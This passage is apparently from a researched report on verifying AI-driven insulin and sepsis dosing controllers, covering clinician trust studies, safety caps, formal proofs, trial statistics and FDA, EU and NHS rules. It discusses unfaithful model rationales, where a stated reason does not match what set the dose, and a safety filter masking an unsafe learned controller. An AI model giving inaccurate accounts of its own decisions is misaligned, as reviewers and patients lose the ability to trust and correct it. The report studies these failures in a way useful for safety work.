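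Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, although those who saw the reasoning were clearly more accurate than those who saw the list. In the two sepsis studies, doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't correlate with how much they looked at the explanations or how closely they followed the explained doses.

A high rating for LLM-T1D's rationales, such as the clinician's praise that Sarkar quotes, doesn't show how many bad doses clinicians would refuse. Doctors may have honestly found the rationales useful because a clear paragraph saves effort and makes a decision easier to discuss with a patient.

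### Why the studies disagree

The intensive-care physicians caught most of the unsafe advice they received, while the doctors in several diagnostic studies missed much of theirs. One reason is probably that the unsafe doses were so extreme. Nagendran and colleagues say they chose them to find a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice, so physicians would probably follow less obviously unsafe advice more often. The physicians had also committed to their own dose before seeing the AI system's, which gave them something to compare it with.

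An insulin error could be obvious or look like a normal dose. Almost any diabetes nurse would question 15 units for the patient at 220 mg/dL, whatever the rationale. But two units is an ordinary dose, and the nurse would have to know that 1.5 units were still active to see that it is dangerous. None of these experiments included a wrong dose that looks normal.

Readers' ability to check the advice against evidence other than the explanation also matters. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify. Spitzer's radiologists could see the scan and were trained to read it, and they rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with or without the reasoning. Kayser's participants also had the X-ray but were less skilled at reading it, and the text swayed them more.

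For insulin, this favours a rationale whose figures the nurse can check against the pump's record. The benefit comes from the record, so a plain display of the same numbers might help as much as a written explanation. People don't always go back to the evidence, as the sepsis experiment showed, but the physicians in it had studied the chart shortly before and may have seen no need to.

The format of the explanation has a separate effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop thinking of others. Single-answer formats leave more room for the reader's own ideas. However, the incorrect advice involved different patients in each of the three formats, so differences between the cases could explain part of the gap between 80% and 30%. A controller that offered "0.5, 1 or 2 units" might similarly keep clinicians from considering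 zero when that is the right dose.

A better trial for insulin would randomly assign nurses to see only the dose, the dose with a fluent rationale, or the dose with its calculation. It would include correct doses, extreme errors and errors that look like ordinary doses, and count how many of each the nurses stopped. Nagendran and colleagues propose a similar design for sepsis, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none. It is important to count the correct doses that nurses refuse, because an explanation that made them refuse every dose would also catch every error.

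### When nobody reads the rationale first

All these studies put a person between the advice and the patient. The physicians in the sepsis simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses because the researchers asked them about each one. A closed loop gives doses without asking anyone, even while the patient is asleep, so a rationale could help every reader spot bad doses without preventing any of them.

Adding an approval step wouldn't solve this. The physicians wearing eye trackers averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, reviewing the 288 decisions an insulin controller makes each day would take 26 hours. At the 43 seconds Kayser's participants spent on an X-ray with a written explanation, it would still take almost three and a half hours a day, with some reviews in the middle of the night.

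Software could flag a few decisions for a person to review, such as unusually large doses, if the pump withheld those doses until she answered. The software would then have to recognise a dangerous dose before she could read the reason for it.

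## What does show that a medical controller is safe?

LLM-T1D's safety layer applies its two rules whatever the model writes. The first is the cap on insulin on board. If a patient's cap is 3.0 units and she has 2.5 on board, the layer cuts a proposed 2.0 units to

3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 units

The second rule blocks all insulin except the basal flow when glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling faster than 2 mg/dL a minute. If glucose is 95 and falling by 3 a minute, the rule reduces a proposed dose of 0.5 units to zero. Sarkar gives these thresholds as examples, so a real device might use others.

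The rules are short enough for a tester to try every combination of inputs, but they don't always prevent low glucose. The cap keeps active insulin at or below 3.0 units, which can still be too much. For a patient at 130 with a sensitivity factor of 50, 3.0 units could lower glucose by 150. The second rule also misses slower falls. Glucose that drops by 1.9 a minute gets from 99 to 70 in about 15 minutes without triggering it.

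### A dose that both rules let through

Suppose the sensor reads a steady 250 while the patient's true glucose is 90. She has no insulin on board, and her sensitivity factor is 50. With a target of 110, the correction formula gives 2.8 units, so a controller that proposes 1.0 looks cautious. The dose is under the cap, and the reading is neither low nor falling, so the layer lets it through. Her true glucose then goes to about

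90 − (1.0 × 50) = 40 mg/dL

The rationale, "glucose is high, so a small correction is due", is faithful, because the controller gave the dose in response to the reading of 250. The dose is still dangerous, and if the sensor stays at 250, the same rationale would support further doses until the controller reaches the cap.

A much lower cap of 0.4 units would keep her glucose from falling below 70. But she might need more than 4 units for an ordinary dinner, so the cap would leave her glucose high for hours after every meal.

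Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, point out that an algorithm can't, in general, tell a faulty reading from a true one, though software can recognise some typical faults. The controller in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* has rules for lost signals and for false readings caused by pressure on the sensor. The FDA recommends that such systems deal with sensor errors, according to *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021). For the patient at 90, the surest check is a fingerstick, which one of the language models that Li and colleagues tested requested when its sensor read too high.

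Caps also don't prevent too little insulin. Both rules can only reduce a dose, so a controller that never gave extra insulin would always satisfy them. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) note that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. They warn that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is active. LLM-T1D's emergency response, a low preset flow and an alert, is therefore better than shutting the pump off, although a low flow can't cover a large meal.

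### What a proof covers

A simulation follows one virtual patient through one day. Formal verification tries to cover every day that fits a stated description.

Chen and colleagues applied it to a simple controller that switches between five preset insulin rates as the sensor reading crosses fixed thresholds. Their software starts with every glucose level from 120 to 160 at once. It then calculates a range wide enough to contain everything the patient model could do in the next short stretch of time, and repeats this until it has covered 12 hours. If the range never reaches 70, no night that fits the description can reach 70 in the model. (If it does reach 70, that may be a false alarm, because the calculated range is wider than the true one.)

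They wanted to show that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 300, and that it stays between 70 and 180 for the last two hours of the night. They report that their improved software could do this in under half an hour per run. But they assume a narrow set of conditions. The patient eats one meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start and nothing afterwards, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 mg/dL. The model uses one published set of values for the patient's body and leaves out exercise. The sensor that read 250 was wrong by 160, so a proof like this wouldn't cover that patient.

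Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, have a more ambitious theorem. Their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 at all times, with no notice of meals, for any patient whose characteristics lie within stated limits. The proof shows that whenever glucose reaches either edge of the range, it must turn back. At the lower edge the controller has already stopped asking for insulin. For a patient whose resting glucose is 80, the model's rate of change at 70 is

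(0.028 × 10) − (remaining insulin action × 70) mg/dL per minute

The first term is the body's tendency to return to its resting level, and the second is the effect of insulin that is still working. Glucose turns back only if the remaining insulin action is below 0.004 per minute. The theorem requires six conditions of this kind. It also assumes known limits on how fast a meal can raise glucose and how wrong the controller's estimates can be.

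The most important assumption is the patient model, which has only three variables and treats insulin as going straight into the blood. A real pump puts insulin under the skin, where it keeps seeping into the blood after the pump stops. Singh and colleagues leave this delay, and the sensor's own lag, to future work. They also ran the controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 variables. With three meals a day, glucose was above 180 for an average of 6.6% of the time, though it never fell below 70 in any of the six virtual patients. Those are good results, but the theorem had ruled out any time above 180.

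Some safety guarantees are only statistical. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) describes a search for PID controllers with at least a 95% chance of keeping a virtual patient's blood glucose between 72 and 288 mg/dL. None met the target. The best came close, with a 99% interval for that probability of 94.2% to 99.2%.

It's often easier to search for a failure than to prove that there isn't one. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* describes such a search on a controller that shuts off the insulin pump when it predicts low glucose. An earlier prototype had already been through Phase I and II clinical trials. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, some patterns of sensor noise could mislead the controller's forecasts and keep it from shutting off the pump when it should. The search found no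 case in which the controller commanded excess insulin while glucose was already low, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no such case exists. It's also unclear how often real sensors produce the harmful noise.

Engineers can also prove properties of the software itself. Venugopalan and colleagues translated the part of their system that delivers insulin into Dafny, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. They found and fixed nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were correct, and the bugs were in parts that seemed less critical, such as the user settings. A review of rationales would be unlikely to find such bugs. However, the proofs apply only to the Dafny version. The phone runs a version in another language, which the team updates by hand to match and tests against the Dafny version.

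### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another approach, called a Simplex architecture, lets an unverified controller choose the doses but keeps a simple, verified one as a backup. A switch gives the backup control before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* with a ground rover whose backup controller just brakes, so the switch has to act while the rover still has room to stop.

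For insulin, the simplest backup is to give no more correction doses. The insulin already in the body keeps working, so the equivalent of the braking distance is

insulin on board × insulin sensitivity factor

To check a dose, the switch adds it to the insulin on board, multiplies the total by the patient's correction factor, and subtracts the result from her glucose. The dose is acceptable if the answer is 70 or above. If a patient is at 220 with 1.5 units on board and a factor of 50, one more unit would bring her to 220 − (2.5 × 50) = 95, so the switch would accept it. Two more would bring her to 45, so the switch would reject them. Unlike a fixed cap, this limit tightens as glucose falls. At 130, it allows her only 1.2 units on board in total.

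The guarantee assumes that the switch knows the true state of the system. Phan and colleagues say that the full state can usually be reconstructed from past measurements, but that the process is error-prone. With the faulty sensor, the switch would calculate 250 − 50 = 200 and approve the dose that takes the patient to 40. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes a different assumption by showing that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe.

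GlucOS uses a related design, and one person has worn the full system. A neural network proposes doses, and a simple PID controller limits them. The network's doses can exceed the PID controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, which is 2.25 units for someone who needs 0.75 units an hour. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the glucose the body releases on its own can offset the extra insulin over the next three hours. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that glucose could still go low in the meantime.

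The limit was tested on 21 virtual patients by multiplying every dose from the network by ten. Without the limit, the patients spent all their time below 70. With it, they spent 78% of their time in range. When the network dosed correctly, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 88% to about 87%. The limit would have worked just as well if a language model had attached an excellent rationale to each tenfold dose.

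GlucOS also compares the patient's response to insulin with the expected response. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system stops insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the user. Over 90 days, this check was active 9% of the time for the person wearing the full system. In the week that the team examined closely, exercise caused all five episodes that lasted half an hour or more. The check helps when the body suddenly becomes more sensitive to insulin, but it wouldn't help with a sensor stuck at 250 mg/dL, because the readings would show no fall.

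A safety layer can also make a bad controller look good. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum. In one method, a filter replaced each unsafe action during training, and the controller learned from the replacement. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, these controllers took an unsafe action in every run. Controllers penalized for unsafe actions took none. Developers who train a dosing model behind a filter should therefore also test it in simulation without the filter.

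### Teaching a sepsis system to avoid four mistakes

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) also used penalties to try to make sepsis dosing safer. They worked on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour block. It learned from the hospital records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, as Nagendran and colleagues describe.

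The researchers defined four hazards with help from clinical experts. The last column shows how often doctors in the records made the unsafe choice when the situation arose.

| Situation | Unsafe choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
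| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each of these choices. The doctors had made an unsafe choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, the original AI Clinician at 20,079, and the retrained version at 18,929. The retrained version made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors, but still made them at 1.9% of decision points.

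The retrained system recommends four specific mistakes less often on one set of old records. This doesn't prove that the system is safe, or even that patients would do better with it. Festor and colleagues didn't assess what happened to patients after these choices, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

The labels are also imperfect. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and probably not every case was a mistake. They did it more often with patients who were less ill, and some of the sicker patients they left untreated may have been dying patients whose treatment they had chosen to limit.

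A fixed rule could have prevented all 18,929 unsafe recommendations, but it would also have blocked choices that were right for unusual patients. For example, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure after some kinds of bleeding around the brain. A penalty is a reasonable compromise for an adviser whose recommendations a doctor can refuse, but it would be much too weak on its own in a closed loop, where nobody can.

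### From simulation to patients

Proofs and limits depend on assumptions about patients, so developers also have to test the controller under increasingly realistic conditions. Sarkar's plan for LLM-T1D follows a common sequence of simulation, replay on recorded data, silent running (often called shadow mode), supervised studies and outpatient trials.

**Simulation** lets developers try tenfold overdoses, broken sensors and missed meals without hurting anyone. They can also test whether a controller copes with unfamiliar patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight learning methods designed to respect safety limits. Controllers that stayed within the limits on the virtual patients used in training often broke them on new ones.

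Kwon and colleagues added a filter that forecasts each patient's glucose and discourages doses likely to send it too low or too high. The filter raised time in range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger methods. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because it mostly makes risky doses less likely instead of forbidding them. It also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors made it overreact.

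**Replay** runs the controller on recorded data from real patients, including the gaps and noise that simulators tend to leave out. It can reveal absurd doses and software that fails when a reading is missing. It can't show what the controller's doses would have done. If a patient received 1 unit at six o'clock and the controller would have given 2, the seven o'clock reading still reflects the 1 unit. Much of the evidence on AI for sepsis has this limit. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies of AI-guided fluid treatment rely on past records. It concludes that unsupervised use will require stronger evidence.

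**Silent running** connects the controller to a live patient but not to the pump. Developers can see whether it keeps up in real time and compare its doses with those the patient receives. However, another controller or a doctor controls the patient's glucose throughout, so the test doesn't show how the new controller responds to the effects of its own mistakes.

**Supervised trials** are the first stage at which the controller's own doses change the glucose levels it must respond to next. Staff can measure glucose independently and give sugar if it falls. Trials at home then add exercise, restaurant meals and badly fitted sensors, with less help nearby.

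**Monitoring in use** has to continue after that, because some problems appear only with long use or in unusual patients, and others come from the equipment. Over eleven months, GlucOS completed 96.5% of its dosing cycles. It missed about ten a day, mostly because the phone and the pump couldn't communicate. A simulator without a radio link would not show those communication failures.

### How many decisions, and how many days?

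A controller that makes 288 decisions a day and gives flawed rationales for 10% of them produces about 29 flawed rationales a day. If reviewers check 100 random rationales and find no flaws, the true share of flawed rationales could still be about 3%, or nearly 9 a day.

That limit, which came up earlier, follows from the chance of finding no flaws when the true share is p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is 5% when p is about 3%, so the upper 95% limit is about 3%. In general, after n checks with no failures, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three).

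A count of flawed rationales doesn't measure harm, so it makes more sense to count days on which patients wore the controller and didn't have severe hypoglycaemia. The same rule applies:

| If nobody has a severe low in | Patient-days | Upper limit on the daily rate | Upper limit per wearer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 11 months | 330 | 1 in 110 | 3.3 |
| 20 people for 90 days | 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 0.6 |
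| 100 people for six months | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.06 |
| 300 people for a year | 109,500 | 1 in 36,500 | 0.01 |

Even a trial as impressive as the one in the third row couldn't rule out about 6,000 severe lows a year if 100,000 people then used the controller. The true number could be far smaller.

These limits assume that the days are independent and resemble future use. Testing the controller for one day on each of 300 people reveals much more about how it treats different bodies than testing it for 300 days on one person. Developers can get a tiny upper limit by simulating millions of days, but that limit applies only to the simulated patients.

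### Where rationales help

Rationales can still be useful in this work, mainly because they help people decide where to look.

Rationales can help developers find faults. Suppose that during silent running, a controller proposes much more insulin than the patient's current pump on 200 occasions. Developers might notice that 60 of the rationales mention a recent meal when the patient hadn't eaten. That could point to a wrong clock setting or to meal records that the software never clears. The developers would then correct the suspected input and rerun those cases to see whether the doses change. This could save them a long search, and a false lead would waste an afternoon without giving any patient a bad dose.

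Investigators can use rationales in a similar way after an incident. If the patient with the faulty sensor is found unconscious, "glucose is high" directs them to the reading of 250, and the ambulance crew's blood test would show that the reading was wrong. Investigators would still need the sensor data, the proposed dose and the delivered dose to confirm what happened.

Users can also learn from rationales. A user who learns about stacked doses from her pump may wait before adding her own correction, and can apply the same knowledge if the pump fails and she has to inject by hand. Users can prevent some harm if they know what is coming. In a two-month study of GlucOS's alerts, which warn of low glucose about 15 minutes ahead, six students' time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no comparison group, and the alerts gave a forecast without a rationale. A short explanation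 of what to do next might help further, if a diabetes educator has checked the advice as carefully as she would check a printed leaflet.

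## What do regulators ask of explanations and of closed-loop devices?

Before a company can sell a closed-loop insulin controller in the United States, the FDA requires clinical data, tests of what happens when parts fail, and a log of the commands sent to the pump. It doesn't require a reason for each dose. Reasons do matter for software that advises doctors, which can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can check the basis of the advice herself.

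A controller still needs clinical data even if its rationales are excellent. If doctors can't see the basis for an advisory system's advice, the system is still a regulated device, even with excellent trial results.

### Evidence for a closed loop

The binding American rules for insulin controllers date from the FDA's review of Control-IQ, one of the conventional systems mentioned earlier. Its maker, Tandem Diabetes Care, applied to the FDA in July 2019. That December the FDA created a new device category for it, with conditions that later controllers must meet to be included. Controllers that don't meet them go through the stricter process for the riskiest devices. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the conditions.

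| What the maker must provide | What it has to cover |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | Performance in the people and situations the device is meant for |
| Human-factors study | Whether the intended users can operate it safely |
| Communication tests | Safe treatment when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump |
| Hazard tracing | A control for every hazard, validated in the final design |
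| Event log | Commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Training and labelling | Known limits, and the rates of severe low glucose and other harms in the clinical study |

The FDA can also require data collection after launch to watch for rare harms, which even a good trial can miss. Makers must warn against using a device in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them.

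No item on the list is an explanation of a dose. The closest is the event log, which records what the controller ordered but not why. LLM-T1D would not meet the requirement in the first row, because Sarkar reports only simulations.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is not binding and is broader, covering ventilators, anaesthesia machines and blood-pressure systems as well as insulin pumps. The FDA recommends that makers test the device in the worst conditions they can foresee, including noisy or missing sensor data, a failing pump and a patient whose response to the drug changes. It also suggests limits on the total amount delivered, counting any drug that the body hasn't yet responded to, which for insulin means a cap on insulin on board.

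Makers can do some of this testing on simulated patients. But the FDA generally expects them to test on a different patient model from the one used to design the controller, and wants them to check the test model against independent data. A controller trained and scored on the same virtual patients would need more evidence.

The guidance has no specific recommendations for machine learning. Makers should describe the model, its training method and its training data, and discuss their test plan with the FDA. A company with a language-model controller would therefore have to work out much of its evidence with the agency case by case.

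The FDA asks for "operational transparency", which means that users can tell what the device is doing. They should be able to see which mode it is in, how much drug it has given, and whether it is close to its limits. If it switches to a backup mode because of a fault, it should display the reason.

One reason is that a good controller can mask an illness. Suppose an infection doubles a patient's need for insulin. The controller gives twice as much, her glucose stays near 120, and no alarm sounds. A display of the insulin delivered over the past day would reveal the change, but a rationale for each dose, such as "glucose is slightly above target", might not.

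The FDA also says that if a device's instructions rely on the user to notice an unsafe situation and step in, the maker should provide test results showing that this protection is adequate. A company that relies on patients to catch bad doses by reading the rationales would therefore have to test this with real users, and the experiments on clinicians described earlier suggest that the protection might not work.

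### When a doctor can check the basis

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA issued its first final interpretation of the exemption in 2022, which drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency published a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it still listed as final in early September.

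Software has to meet all four conditions to be exempt.

| Condition | Does a closed-loop insulin controller meet it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a sensor | No. The FDA gives continuous glucose readings as an example of a pattern |
| It works with medical information, such as a single lab result or a guideline | Not for its main input, the stream of glucose readings |
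| It supports a professional's decision without directing it | No. It commands a pump, and its user is a patient |
| It lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | No. Nobody reviews the dose before delivery |

A better rationale could help with only the last condition, and it wouldn't be enough to meet it. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet this condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

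Involving a doctor in the decision doesn't guarantee an exemption either. A sepsis adviser that analysed a continuous blood-pressure signal and recommended a vasopressor dose for the next hour would still be a device, because of both the signal and the urgency. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

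For a doctor to review the basis of a recommendation, the FDA suggests that she should have, in plain language:

- the software's purpose and the patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, and how good they have to be
- how the developers built the algorithm, on what data, and how it performed in clinical studies
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or corrupted data

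Most of this describes the software as a whole, so the maker could write it once. A paragraph about tonight's dose covers at most part of the last item. "The sensor disagrees with the last fingerstick" would help a doctor review the dose more than "glucose is high, so a small correction is due".

The FDA doesn't ask makers to show that the basis their software displays is what actually determined its recommendation. This may matter less for software that only advises a doctor. If the screen shows every number in the correction formula, she can work out the dose herself and compare it with the advice. It matters more when she can't redo the decision from the facts on the screen, because then she has to trust the software's explanation.

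### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, so an insulin controller run by a language model would almost certainly count as high-risk under the Act.

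Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its "deployers", professional users such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A patient who wears a pump at home isn't a deployer.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every dose.

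Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only a separate list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that help decide who qualifies for public healthcare and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Dosing insulin isn't on the list, so Article 86 doesn't give pump wearers a right to a reason for each dose.

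These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 would therefore apply to an insulin controller from August 2028. That may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct scope of most of these duties and rely on device law instead.

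### Explanations in NHS safety files

Britain's National Health Service has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a safety case, monitoring after launch and a hazard log. The hazard log lists what could go wrong, the controls against it and the evidence that those controls work.

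According to Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, both standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input, and neither defines what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should look like. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five stages, from the first search for hazards to monitoring in use. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tried it in a working NHS service.

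Gigiu illustrates this with an invented early-warning system for sepsis. Using SHAP, a feature-importance method, the developers find that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. They record this in the hazard log, retrain the model and check that the balance has improved. After launch, they repeat the analysis to see whether the model's reliance on each input has shifted.

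SHAP measures how a model's output varies with its inputs, so developers would have a good chance of using it to find real faults in an insulin controller. They might find that the dose depends on the time of day, or that a software update has made the controller stop using insulin on board as an input.

For language models, Gigiu also suggests summaries of the chain of thought, "rationale tracing" that links an output to its source, and maps of the words the model attended to. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention maps explain a model's output, and a summary of the chain of thought may not be faithful either.

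The earlier example was a controller that gives half a unit of insulin at every reading near 220, regardless of how much insulin is already active. Two teams of reviewers could fill in the same line of its hazard log quite differently.

| | Team that reads rationales | Team that changes inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Dose ignores active insulin | Dose ignores active insulin |
| Check | Read 100 rationales | Raise active insulin from 1.5 to 3 units in 100 cases |
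| Finding | All 100 cite active insulin | The dose stays at half a unit |
| Entry in the log | Controlled | Not controlled |

The first team's entry is worse than an empty line, because an empty line would prompt someone to ask for a test.

Later stages might not correct the mistake. Gigiu recommends monitoring whether a model's rationales stay consistent over time, but this controller could cite active insulin every month and look stable. After an overdose, investigators who trusted the log might rule out the real cause. An unfaithful rationale can also lead the team to spend time on a hazard that doesn't exist, for example if it mentions the time of day even though it has no effect on the dose.

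Gigiu anticipates some of this, calling explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and saying that they shouldn't replace performance, bias and safety testing. But the same paper also calls them "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material", and a safety officer could rely on either statement. The proposal includes checks that change an input and observe the result, which would expose the half-unit fault if someone ran them on the controller. Making these checks compulsory whenever a safety case includes a rationale would be a simple improvement.

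### Does any rule require a faithful explanation?

Neither the FDA's requirements for closed-loop devices nor its conditions for advisory software include a test of faithfulness, and neither do Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act. According to Gigiu, the NHS standards don't define interpretability for AI models. Gigiu mentions faithfulness as a concern and asks developers to report how stable their explanations are, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

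A maker could still have to test its rationales because of its claims about them. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be correct. If they state that "the rationale shows why the controller chose each dose", the maker should be able to prove it. The maker could avoid having to do so by calling the rationale "a plain-language comment on each dose", without changing what the model writes.

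In the United States, a manufacturer that lists the rationale in its hazard analysis as a protection against overdoses has to validate it like any other control. The obvious test would be a trial with planted errors, to see whether users catch them. The result would not depend only on whether the rationale is faithful, because an unfaithful one could happen to draw attention to the right number, and even a faithful one could fail if nobody is awake to read it.
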